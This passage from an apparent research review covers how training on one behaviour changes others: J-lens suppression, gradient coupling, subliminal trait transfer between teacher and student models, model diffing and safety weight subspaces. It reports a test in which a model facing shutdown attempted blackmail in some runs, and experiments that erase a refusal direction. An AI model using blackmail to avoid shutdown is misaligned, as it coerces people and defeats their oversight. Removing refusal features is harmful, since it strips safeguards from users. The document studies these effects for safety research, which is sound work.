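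Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every token, across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens. On ordinary text, this changed most predictions far less than it changed answers to two-step questions, where accuracy fell nearly to zero under the heaviest version. Across fourteen tasks, the results divided sharply:

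- Performance stayed at or near normal on multiple-choice knowledge questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.
- It fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, open trivia questions, two-step reasoning, translation and writing sonnets.

Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

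The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independence from the J-space, which would make part of the finding true by definition. The tasks the model could still do also involve choosing a label or finding an answer in the prompt, while most of those it failed require it to produce words of its own. J-lens directions represent words the model might say, so removing them could damage its ability to produce answers in general. Sparing the ten most likely next tokens protects the next word but not the words after it. The model could still predict ordinary text, but that is only partial evidence against this explanation, because the exception protects next-word prediction.

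Most of these experiments told the model to think of something or asked it a question that required doing so. Two of the findings concern activity that no one requested, which is closer to the off-target activity in dispute. In one, the researchers told a model not to think about a named thing while it copied a sentence. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five J-lens readings in 93% of trials, against 17% in the same model before its training as an assistant. Both versions copied the sentence perfectly. The assistant training apparently strengthened this activity, but the researchers have not established whether it responds to the failure to suppress the thought or to the instruction itself.

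The other finding includes a test of whether the model uses the extra computation. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that he is about to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens before the model had written anything. When the directions for these and related words were removed, the model described the scenario as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none in 180. The main comparison is with an unaltered model, so general disruption may account for some of the 13 attempts. If the effect is specific to these directions, the model's unrequested assessment of the situation was helping to prevent blackmail in a small share of runs. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

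Anthropic's researchers ran these experiments on the company's own models. Outside checks are beginning, and *J-Space*, a write-up on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small J-lens example on an open model.

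## Predicting the effect from shared weights

Once an experimenter has found off-target activity in a network, they can estimate how the next training step will change that activity before taking the step. The estimate requires only two lists of numbers, both from the network's current state.

### The rule for a single step

Let $L$ be the loss for the target behaviour. Its gradient, $\nabla L$, has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which $L$ rises as that weight increases. A plain gradient step changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number. Let $g$ be any off-target quantity that depends on the weights, such as a probe's reading of B. For a small step, the change in $g$ is roughly the change in each weight times the sensitivity of $g$ to that weight, added up over all the weights:

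$$\Delta g \approx -\eta\,\nabla g\cdot\nabla L = -\eta\sum_i \frac{\partial g}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

A weight contributes to the sum only if both $g$ and $L$ depend on it. If the product is positive, $g$ falls along with the loss, and if it is negative, $g$ rises. If the product is zero, $g$ does not change to a first approximation, either because it shares no weights with the target or because the contributions of the shared weights cancel.

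A minimal example has three weights, $a$, $u$ and $v$, all starting at 1. The weight $a$ feeds both a target output $ua$ and an off-target output $va$. An engineer trains the target output toward 0 with the loss $L = \tfrac12(ua)^2$ and learning rate $\eta = 0.1$. The gradient of $L$ is 1 for $a$, 1 for $u$ and 0 for $v$, so one step lowers $a$ and $u$ to 0.9. The target output falls to 0.81, and the off-target output falls to 0.9 even though it doesn't appear in the loss. The gradient of $va$ is 1 for $a$, 0 for $u$ and 1 for $v$, so its dot product with the gradient of $L$ is 1, and the rule predicts the off-target change of −0.1 exactly. If the engineer freezes $a$, only $u$ changes, and the off-target output stays at 1.

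When $a$ is free to move, $a$ and $u$ remain equal at every later step, so the off-target output is always the square root of the target output. When training has cut the target output to 0.01, the off-target output has fallen to 0.1. Training the target toward 2 instead would have raised the off-target output through the same weight, to 1.1 after the first step.

A zero product at one step does not guarantee independence over a long run. Suppose $u$ starts at 0 and the engineer trains the target output toward 1. At first $a$ has no effect on the target output because it is multiplied by $u$, which is 0. The product is therefore zero, and the first step changes only $u$, raising it to 0.1. Now $a$ affects the target output, so the second step raises $a$ to 1.009. The off-target output eventually settles at about 1.26, a quarter above where it started.

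The prediction can also fail in a real network for two more reasons. First, the rule leaves out terms that are tiny for one small step but can add up over thousands of steps. Second, many developers train with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step separately for each weight. A zero product of the two gradients then no longer means zero change, even to a first approximation, so the experimenter has to multiply $\nabla g$ by the actual change in the weights.

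### How long the prediction lasts

In the example with $u = 0$, the product changed because training changed how much the target depended on the shared weight. In a real network, the size of this effect depends on how much training changes the network's features.

In lazy training, which happens in certain very wide networks, the features barely change because small changes to a great many weights are enough to fit the examples. The outputs then behave almost like a linear function of the weights, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) uses this approximation in its proofs. Lazy training can still change an off-target output, since small changes to shared weights add up. But the output gradients stay close to their starting values, so an experimenter who measures them at the start can in principle predict the whole run.

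Feature-learning training, also called rich training, changes the features, so the experimenter has to keep measuring the product. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) put a small network in this regime by giving it very small starting weights. The network received a picture of a blob and a cue that indicated whether to classify the blob by its horizontal or vertical position. When the two tasks were mixed during training, the network learned both perfectly. Its hidden layer represented them along perpendicular axes and suppressed whichever position the current task did not need. When the network was trained on one task and then the other, the second overwrote the first, and the network applied the second rule whatever the cue.

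The network and the tasks were the same in both cases, and only the order of the examples differed. In a feature-learning network, then, the amount of coupling depends partly on the training history, so the architecture and the two tasks are not enough to predict it.

### Decay and starvation

According to the rule, training the target cannot change an off-target quantity that shares no weights with it. Weight decay, a common addition to the loss, is an exception. It adds the term $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, and so multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = \lambda = 0.1$, the factor is 0.99. If the target needs a weight, the rest of the gradient counteracts this shrinkage. Nothing counteracts it for a weight used only by B, so 37% of that weight is left after 100 steps.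 If B's output is proportional to the product of two such weights, 13% of the output is left.

An experimenter could easily mistake this decline for entanglement, but it would also appear in a matched control with the same weight decay and the same number of steps. Weight decay cannot have been acting on B's encoding in the small network of Samanta and colleagues, because the encoding's length did not change when B was absent from every input.

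A network can also fail to learn a feature because another feature already lets it classify the same examples correctly. *Gradient Starvation* studies this in networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For two classes, the error signal from an example is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. This probability starts at about 0.5. Once the network has learned one feature well enough to reach 0.99, the signal has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was. A second feature that would help with the same examples then gets almost no gradient. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a similar effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

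Under Pezeshki and colleagues' more exact definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first in the data lowers the network's final response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified case, a lazy network with two classes and two features of unequal strength that are slightly mixed across the examples.

They also tested it on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, where the network had to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures, but in only 10% of the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, so it was relying mainly on colour. The researchers then replaced weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident that the error signal disappears. The test score rose to 68.4%. The highest possible score was 75%, because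 a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong.

When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colours, the two networks did equally badly, at 9.4%. The penalty had therefore left colour in the network and let the shape of the digit develop alongside it. The researchers acknowledge that they chose their settings with access to the test pictures, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for the penalty as a practical remedy.

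Starvation concerns features that could help with the target, since an irrelevant feature gets no error signal in the first place. If B predicts the same answer as another feature, training can leave B weak even though nothing penalises it. A feature learned in an earlier stage may also weaken, because weight decay continues to shrink it after the signal that maintained it has gone.

### Subliminal learning

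Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), is the clearest case of training on one output changing another. They trained a student network to imitate a teacher network on outputs unrelated to one of the teacher's traits, and the student still acquired that trait.

The paper's simplest demonstration uses handwritten digits. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and a few auxiliary outputs that have no assigned meaning. Training the teacher to recognise digits uses only the digit outputs, but it also changes the auxiliary outputs because both sets are computed from the same hidden layers. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights, sees only random noise, and is trained only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs. Matching them is therefore the target behaviour, and recognising digits is off-target.

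Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this arrangement, which Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, restate. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one gradient step on any output of the teacher cannot move the student away from the teacher's direction of change. The gradient-product rule shows why. Let $d$ be the teacher's total change in weights, and let $J$ be a table whose rows are the gradients of the auxiliary outputs at the shared start. If $d$ is small, the teacher's auxiliary outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$. A student step that reduces the squared difference is then $\Delta\theta = \eta J^{\top}Jd$, and its product with $d$ is

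$$d\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This is zero only if the teacher's training left no trace in the auxiliary outputs. If the teacher itself took just one gradient step on the digit loss, with learning rate $\eta_T$, then $d = -\eta_T\nabla L_{\text{digit}}$. Putting this into the rule gives the effect of the student's step on the digit loss:

$$\Delta L_{\text{digit}} \approx -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \le 0$$

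The student gets better at digits, or at worst stays the same, without seeing any. The argument fails if the student has different starting weights from the teacher, because the gap between their auxiliary outputs then comes mostly from that difference, and closing the gap no longer moves the student along $d$.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested both halves of this prediction in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. A student that started from the teacher's weights recognised 75.16% of real digits, while one that started from different weights recognised 9.52%, about chance level. When they froze the shared layers and trained only the auxiliary weights, accuracy was 8.37%, the same as for an untrained student, because the digit outputs do not depend on the auxiliary weights. When they trained only the shared layers, accuracy was 73.11%. Nearly all the coupling went through the shared layers, as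 it went through $a$ in the small example.

The theorem covers only a small step near the shared starting weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee that the student keeps moving in the teacher's direction over a whole training run. Li and colleagues extend the argument to many steps, but they must assume that the remaining terms behave like noise and average out.

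Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the product of the two gradients throughout training. They used three auxiliary outputs and 100 random starts, and the students averaged 55.28% on real digits. The product was positive on 78% of steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. Two random directions in a network this size (about 270,000 weights) would typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.002, positive or negative. The measured alignment, though small, was enough for the students to learn because it was positive on most steps.

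The researchers then repeated the training, but whenever a student's gradient step would have lowered the digit loss, they subtracted the part of the gradient responsible. Digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the students matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. The transfer therefore depended on the aligned part of the gradient, which the students didn't need to learn the target behaviour. Anyone who already knew the digit gradient could have trained the target behaviour without the side effect.

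However, the correction did not change the steps that raised the digit loss, and that loss rose markedly. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the first-order term explains the full size of the transfer.

### How much of the start has to match

Li and colleagues call shared starting weights a strict prerequisite, but their comparison presumably changed all of those weights at once. Brockers and colleagues changed them one part at a time, distinguishing the hidden layers from the two heads. The heads are the final tables of weights, which convert hidden activations into digit outputs and auxiliary outputs.

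- With new random weights in both hidden layers, the student still learned to recognise digits, provided there were enough auxiliary outputs.
- With a new auxiliary head, the transfer became much weaker.
- With a new digit head, accuracy stayed at chance however many auxiliary outputs there were.

The transfer occurred even when the architecture changed from an ordinary network to a convolutional one, as long as the heads matched. Starting from all the same weights as the teacher was not always enough. When the last hidden layer was very wide, the students' auxiliary head drifted during training and their accuracy collapsed.

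The one-step theorem can't explain the coupling in a student with random hidden layers. This student must learn new features that reproduce the teacher's auxiliary outputs, and its digit head can use those features because the two models' digit heads are also compatible. The coupling here comes from compatible readouts rather than from shared starting weights in the hidden layers.

A language model produces every token with one table of output weights, rather than with separate output heads. In the usual experiment, a teacher model that prefers some animal writes sequences of numbers, which the researchers filter and use to fine-tune a student model. Li and colleagues did this with a preference for cats in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the cat in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a control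 trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

The kind of text mattered too. Li and colleagues had the teacher answer three kinds of prompt. The resulting student chose the cat 90.8% of the time when the prompts were random numbers, 63.1% when they were gibberish and 34.3% when they were medical questions. They attribute the difference to random inputs involving a wider range of the model's features. Three kinds of prompt are too few to confirm that explanation, but the result shows that coupling depends on the training inputs as well as on the network, as do the gradients in the rule.

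*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much teacher and student need to have in common. The study used two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with a control trained on an unaltered model's numbers. The table shows how many students ended with a stronger preference than every control, and the median percentage-point rise in the animal's probability among those students. "Data" means the order of the pretraining text for Pythia and the text itself for OLMo.

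| Teacher and student share | Pythia: above every control | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: above every control | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every row, so it does not require a shared start in language models either. It was 44 times stronger in Pythia and about 4 times stronger in OLMo when teacher and student came from the same model. The medians leave out students that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect, especially in the lower rows. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models required training long enough to damage the student's language ability.

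In Pythia, sharing the starting weights helped more than sharing the order of the data, as we would expect if entanglement came from the starting weights. In OLMo, sharing the text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a possible reason. It argues that teacher and student must have the same internal links between a preference and the numbers a model writes. They need to start out alike only if training on similar data doesn't produce those links by itself.

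Tang and colleagues also found that some of the signal is very simple. They trained students on numbers drawn at random, with the same frequencies as the first numbers in the teacher's sequences but no other structure. These students still showed 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A student that learns only to write certain numbers more often can therefore come to prefer an animal, which requires some link within the student between those numbers and that preference. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces most of the transfer to a few tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things, and reports that fine-tuning a single early layer can be enough for transfer.

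Researchers still disagree about the conditions for transfer. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tested transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, using three animals in each direction, and concluded that none occurred. In one direction, for example, the student named the cat in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before training. This may not contradict Tang and colleagues, who found transfer between Pythia and OLMo in only 14% of runs, because an effect that rare could easily fail to appear in six attempts.

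*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added tables of weights instead of the model's own. But Tang and colleagues got transfer without LoRA, by training all of a model's weights with plain gradient steps. The *LoRA Artifact* paper also found that the preference tended to weaken or vanish when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation, differed between fine-tuning and testing. Testing under only one system prompt could therefore miss an off-target change.

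The coupling also changes during pretraining, and it can be much stronger in one direction than the other. In another set of experiments, Tang and colleagues took saved versions of the same models from different points in pretraining and trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities. A teacher from step 2,000 passed its preference to students from step 8,000 and later. Teachers from those later steps had stronger preferences but passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000.

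## Comparing a network before and after training

An experimenter can test a prediction about B by measuring B before and after training. The inputs and the readout must be the same both times, since a change in either could look like an effect of training. The experimenter also needs a matched control.

Suppose a probe reads B with 80% accuracy in the starting network, 68% after training on A, and 74% after an equally long run on an unrelated target. B fell by 12 points, but the unrelated run cost it 6, so only the other 6 are specific to A. If $m_0$, $m_A$ and $m_C$ are the three measurements, the effect of A is

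$$(m_A - m_0) - (m_C - m_0) = m_A - m_C$$

Both runs begin from the same network, so the starting value of B cancels when their changes in B are compared. The experimenter still needs that value to know whether B grew or shrank overall.

One pair of runs is not enough, because the result may depend on the seed, a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Repeating both runs with several seeds gives several values of $m_A - m_C$, and their spread indicates how much of the effect could be due to chance. Few people can afford to repeat the pretraining of a large language model, so researchers usually vary the seed only for fine-tuning.

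"The same readout" can mean two things. An experimenter can train a probe on the starting network and reuse it unchanged, or train a new probe of the same kind on each network. If training the network merely rotates B's direction, the reused probe will fail and the new one will succeed. The reused probe therefore tests whether B's direction has stayed the same, while the new one tests whether a probe of that kind can find B at all.

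### Early experiments with images

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared trained networks with untrained ones. They generated images of a single shape, choosing the shape, texture and colour independently. They trained each network to name one of these properties, froze it, and then trained linear probes for all three. Each probe chose among seven classes, so chance accuracy was 14.3%.

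Probes could read a lot of information from the networks before any training. A probe on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, identified colour perfectly even though the weights were random. In a second dataset, each image was a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Probes on the same untrained layer identified the large letter and the small one with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. In an untrained ResNet-50, a deeper network, accuracy was about 25%. These results confirm the worry about Panwar and colleagues' probes, which had no untrained baseline.

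Training made the target property easier to read, unless it was already at the ceiling. The other properties became harder to read but stayed above chance, so training had partly suppressed them. But Hermann and Lampinen did not train a control on random labels, and training on any task might have caused some of this decline. Their error bars for these probes come from five splits of the data with the starting weights fixed, so they don't include variation between random seeds.

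When two properties predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Probes had also read colour most easily and texture least easily from the untrained network. The less favoured property was sometimes harder to read after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

In a separate experiment, an easy feature could even displace a more reliable one. The inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which depends on whether two inputs differ. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and probes with a hidden layer did little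 better. Probes could still read single inputs from an unused half with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept the inputs needed to compute the hard feature without computing it.

Comparing a network only before and after training can miss changes that happen in between. When the easy feature matched the label 65% of the time, probes decoded it with about 75% accuracy before training. That accuracy rose early in training, then declined as the network learned the hard feature.

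Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about neglected features. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird, then tested them on similar pictures and on pictures of birds against plain grey. The table gives each network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

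| Training pictures with a matching background | Ordinary test pictures | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Although the last network relied heavily on the background, it recognised birds about as well as the others once the background was gone. But all of these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, so the bird features could come from that earlier training.

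A second experiment used networks that had not been pretrained. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder in the bottom half: a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the halves always agreed during training, the networks used only the top, and scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a new linear classifier on the last convolutional layer, using pictures in which the halves agreed only half the time. The classifier identified the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and clothes, but not for the vehicles. When the halves disagreed in as few as 1% of the networks' training pictures, it identified the vehicles well too, presumably because the exceptions caused errors that the networks could not eliminate using the top half alone.

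Kirichenko and colleagues call their findings "contrary to" those of Hermann and Lampinen in their introduction, but their later statement that the results add to those findings is more accurate. Hermann and Lampinen asked whether a feature had become harder to read than in the untrained network, while Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether it was still readable enough to use. If the accuracy of reading a feature drops from 99% to 90%, the feature has become harder to read but is still readable enough to use. The vehicles and the hard feature in the lists show that a network can also fail to develop a usable version of a feature.

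### Reusing one dictionary of features

The researchers in these experiments knew which properties to look for, but someone who fine-tunes a language model usually does not know what else might change. Model diffing is meant to help find such changes by comparing the internal features of two versions of a network. The simplest method is to train a sparse autoencoder on the original model, freeze it, and pass both models' activations through it. Both sets of activations can then be compared using the same list of directions, called the autoencoder's dictionary.

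*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measures each feature's drift as the change in its average strength over the same $N$ examples. If $z_{i,f}^{(t)}$ is the strength of feature $f$ on example $i$ at training step $t$, the drift by the final step $T$ is

$$\Delta_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{i,f}^{(T)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{i,f}^{(0)}$$

The average can hide a change. If a feature goes from firing on 10% of examples at strength 2 to firing on 20% at strength 1, its average stays at 0.2. The study therefore also records the firing rate, the share of examples on which the feature is active. It then looks for features whose average rises or falls in step with the reward. Many things change steadily during a training run, so such a correlation would need a matched control to count as evidence of coupling.

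A frozen dictionary can only describe a change in terms of the directions it already contains. If training creates a new direction, the dictionary will fail to represent it or represent it as a mixture of old ones. This is a serious problem early in pretraining. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that features' directions keep moving even after their meanings have formed, and settle only late in training. A frozen dictionary is safer for studying fine-tuning, which starts after most of that movement.

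In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model's dictionary still works after fine-tuning. They trained autoencoders on six base models, which had only been pretrained, and applied them to the chat versions. The share of variation that the dictionaries failed to reconstruct rose by about 5% when the text changed from general documents to conversations. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The change of text had a larger effect than the change of model, which illustrates why the inputs must be the same for both models.

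A dictionary could transfer this well simply because fine-tuning barely changed the activations. Galichin and colleagues therefore selected the tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens they calculated two ratios:

- The dictionary's squared error in rebuilding the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations.
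- Of the features active in either version, 10% to 50% were active in both. Each version has 100 active features per token, so the two had between about 18 and 67 in common.

They conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing features. The evidence that recombination happens is stronger than the evidence that it accounts for most of the change. With an error of 0.7, there could be many new features that the old dictionary can't express. The selected tokens are also the ones on which the two versions differed most, and they include no control to show how many of the 100 features an equally large random change would have replaced.

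Their study of refusal is more convincing because it includes interventions. In a small Gemma chat model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones to get a refusal direction. They then chose the 64 old features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate that direction. When they removed this combination from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 1.0 to about 0.1, the same as when they removed the refusal direction itself. Adding it to harmless requests produced refusals about half the time. A combination of the 64 features most selective in the base model had much less effect, and the two lists shared only five features.

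Features that existed before fine-tuning had therefore taken on a new role in refusal, but they do not account for all of it. The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captured only about 26% of that direction's squared length.

### Similar activations, different features

Raw activations can look almost unchanged while the features change a lot, as Chopra found in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Chopra fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on four separate tasks. After training on one of them, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the raw activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original ones. The feature strengths from a frozen autoencoder had a cosine similarity of 0.557 with their original values.

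An activation before fine-tuning can have a high cosine similarity to the one afterwards even if different features are active. Suppose the activation is (10, 2, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 0, 2) afterwards, and the 10 is the same for every input. The cosine similarity is 100/104, or 0.96. An autoencoder subtracts a fixed offset before computing features, which removes the 10 and leaves (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). These have a similarity of 0, because one feature has switched off and another has switched on. If both features were already in the autoencoder's dictionary, it can reconstruct both activations perfectly.

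Galichin and colleagues' result and Chopra's can both be true because fine-tuning preserves the dictionary of features but changes which ones fire on a given input, how often they fire and how strongly.

Chopra also concludes that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task. Chopra calculated the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, pushed the original activations along the most disruptive ones, and counted the features that switched on or off. A language model then sorted these features into categories by their descriptions. At layer 7, half the features affected by training on school mathematics were in the category for unrelated content. At layer 22, features for computer code made up 25% of those affected by training on mathematics and 40% of those affected by training on sentence judgements.

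These percentages come from very short lists. Chopra kept only the ten most affected features for each direction, so the half is five features and the 40% is four. Chopra also did not compare these directions with random ones, which might switch unrelated features just as often. The share of unrelated features depended on the size of the dictionary. For a model fine-tuned to call software tools, it fell from 42.5% with about 16,000 features to 12% with about 262,000, possibly because small dictionaries combine unrelated concepts. Chopra's claim that safety training acts unusually early in the network is similarly weak, because the counts of 30 affected features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 only reflect the choice of three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

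*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives further evidence that fine-tuning alters unrelated content. It tracked a model's representations of entities held out of the fine-tuning. The distances between these representations changed, so they had not all just moved by the same amount in the same direction. The paper interprets this as interference between particular entities.

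### Learning one dictionary for both versions

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features from both versions of the model, so it does not depend on the base model's features. For each input, an encoder takes the two activations and produces one list of feature strengths. A separate decoder for each version then rebuilds that version's activation from the shared list, so each feature has one direction per version. If a feature exists only in the fine-tuned model, its direction in the base model's decoder should shrink to zero length.

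Unfortunately, a direction can also shrink to zero when the feature exists in both versions. Some crosscoders keep their lists short with an L1 penalty, which charges each feature in proportion to its strength times the combined length of its two directions. Let $s$ be the feature's real contribution to one version's activation and $c$ the contribution that the crosscoder assigns to it. In the simplest case, with one feature, training minimises

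$$(s-c)^2 + \lambda c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \max\left(0,\; s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the charge. Take $\lambda = 0.4$ and a feature that contributes 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the base model. The crosscoder assigns it 0.8 and 0. The feature now appears unique to the fine-tuned model, though fine-tuning only strengthened it.

The penalty also allows a crosscoder to split one shared feature into two entries, one for each version. The total penalty is the same either way, so nothing discourages the split, which makes the shared feature look like two features, each unique to one version.

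*Reviving Your MNEME* introduces MNEME, a tool for detecting side effects. It uses another rule, BatchTopK, partly to avoid problems with L1 crosscoders that Julian Minder and colleagues had reported. BatchTopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs. It doesn't penalize strong features, and a split feature would take up two of the limited places instead of one. A second safeguard, latent scaling, removes a feature from the reconstruction and calculates, for each version of the model, what multiple of the feature's direction best fills the gap. In the example above, doing this with the fine-tuned model's direction would give the base model 0.15 of the feature instead of none.

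### Predicting side effects from the differences

MNEME trains its crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text and identifies the features that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened. A language model then describes these features, producing a list of subjects that fine-tuning has probably affected. MNEME needs the fine-tuned model, so unlike the gradient product, it cannot be used to predict side effects before training.

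In the main test, the researchers trained three models to forget hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. They then checked which subjects the models had got worse at in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. MNEME's reported accuracy was 96% for one model and 92% for another, compared with 47% for random guesses. For the third model, the reported figure is 98% in the text but 88% in the chart.

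The study defines "accuracy" as the share of worsened subjects that MNEME named. A tool that named every subject would score 100%, so the figure means little without a count of false alarms. For a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, the study also reports precision, the share of named subjects that had worsened. MNEME's precision was 91.5%, but random guesses reached 100%, so practically every subject on offer must have worsened. In a further test on ordinary instruction data, GPT-4o served as a baseline by guessing the side effects from the kind of fine-tuning, and it scored slightly higher than MNEME (94.1% against 92.9%). MNEME's feature differences are informative, but it is not clear that they predict side effects better than an educated guess.

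### Safety training and the weights it shares

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, compared changes in weights instead of activations. They asked whether safety training uses directions in weight space that other training does not. If it does, developers could protect a model's safety by keeping later fine-tuning out of those directions.

They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which had been trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They then split the difference into directions and ranked them by how much of the change each accounted for. They fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the top directions. As a control, they kept the part along random directions instead.

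In both mathematics and harmful fine-tuning, the top directions contained about the same share of the change as an equal number of random directions. But the top directions influenced behaviour more in both cases. Keeping them preserved more of the mathematics gain after mathematics training, and more of the harmfulness after harmful training, than keeping random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore interpret them as directions in which the model is generally sensitive, rather than as safety directions.

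They also mixed the two kinds of training, with 20% harmful examples. In a Qwen model with three billion parameters, this raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 0.61 to 0.73 and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the models, removing the top directions from the change produced by mixed training reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random directions did, and removed more of the gain in mathematics. This supports the entanglement view, because the developer could not, at least with these directions, filter out the harm and keep the gain in mathematics.

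To look for any other safety directions, the researchers measured the overlap between pairs of changes. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold the main directions of two changes, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ directions each, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top}Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Q_V^{\top}Q_W$. The overlap is 1 if one set of directions lies entirely within the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Two random sets of 100 directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions would average 0.05. All the pairs overlapped more than chance. The mathematics and harmful changes overlapped most in the aligned models. In models trained only for safety, the closest pair was mathematics and safety.

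High overlap does not prove that one kind of training will affect the other. For example, two changes to a table of weights could be $uv_1^{\top}$ and $uv_2^{\top}$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular. Both have the single main direction $u$, so the overlap is 1, but the sum of the products of their matching entries is 0. If each change were one plain gradient step, the rule from the previous section would predict that, to a first approximation, neither affects the other.

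Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar result for activations. Those produced by two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those produced by mathematics prompts. This is compatible with the refusal direction that Galichin and colleagues removed, because harmful and harmless prompts can share most of the directions along which activations vary and still differ, on average, along one. A direction that controls refusal can therefore exist even if no region of the network is reserved for safety.

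### How much changed inside, and how much outside

A single number, such as the distance that the weights or activations moved, is a poor guide to how a network's behaviour changed during training. In an extreme case reported by Samanta and colleagues, changing a single bias brought back much of a silent output. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that fine-tuning runs that move the weights by comparable distances can differ in how well the model still generalises.

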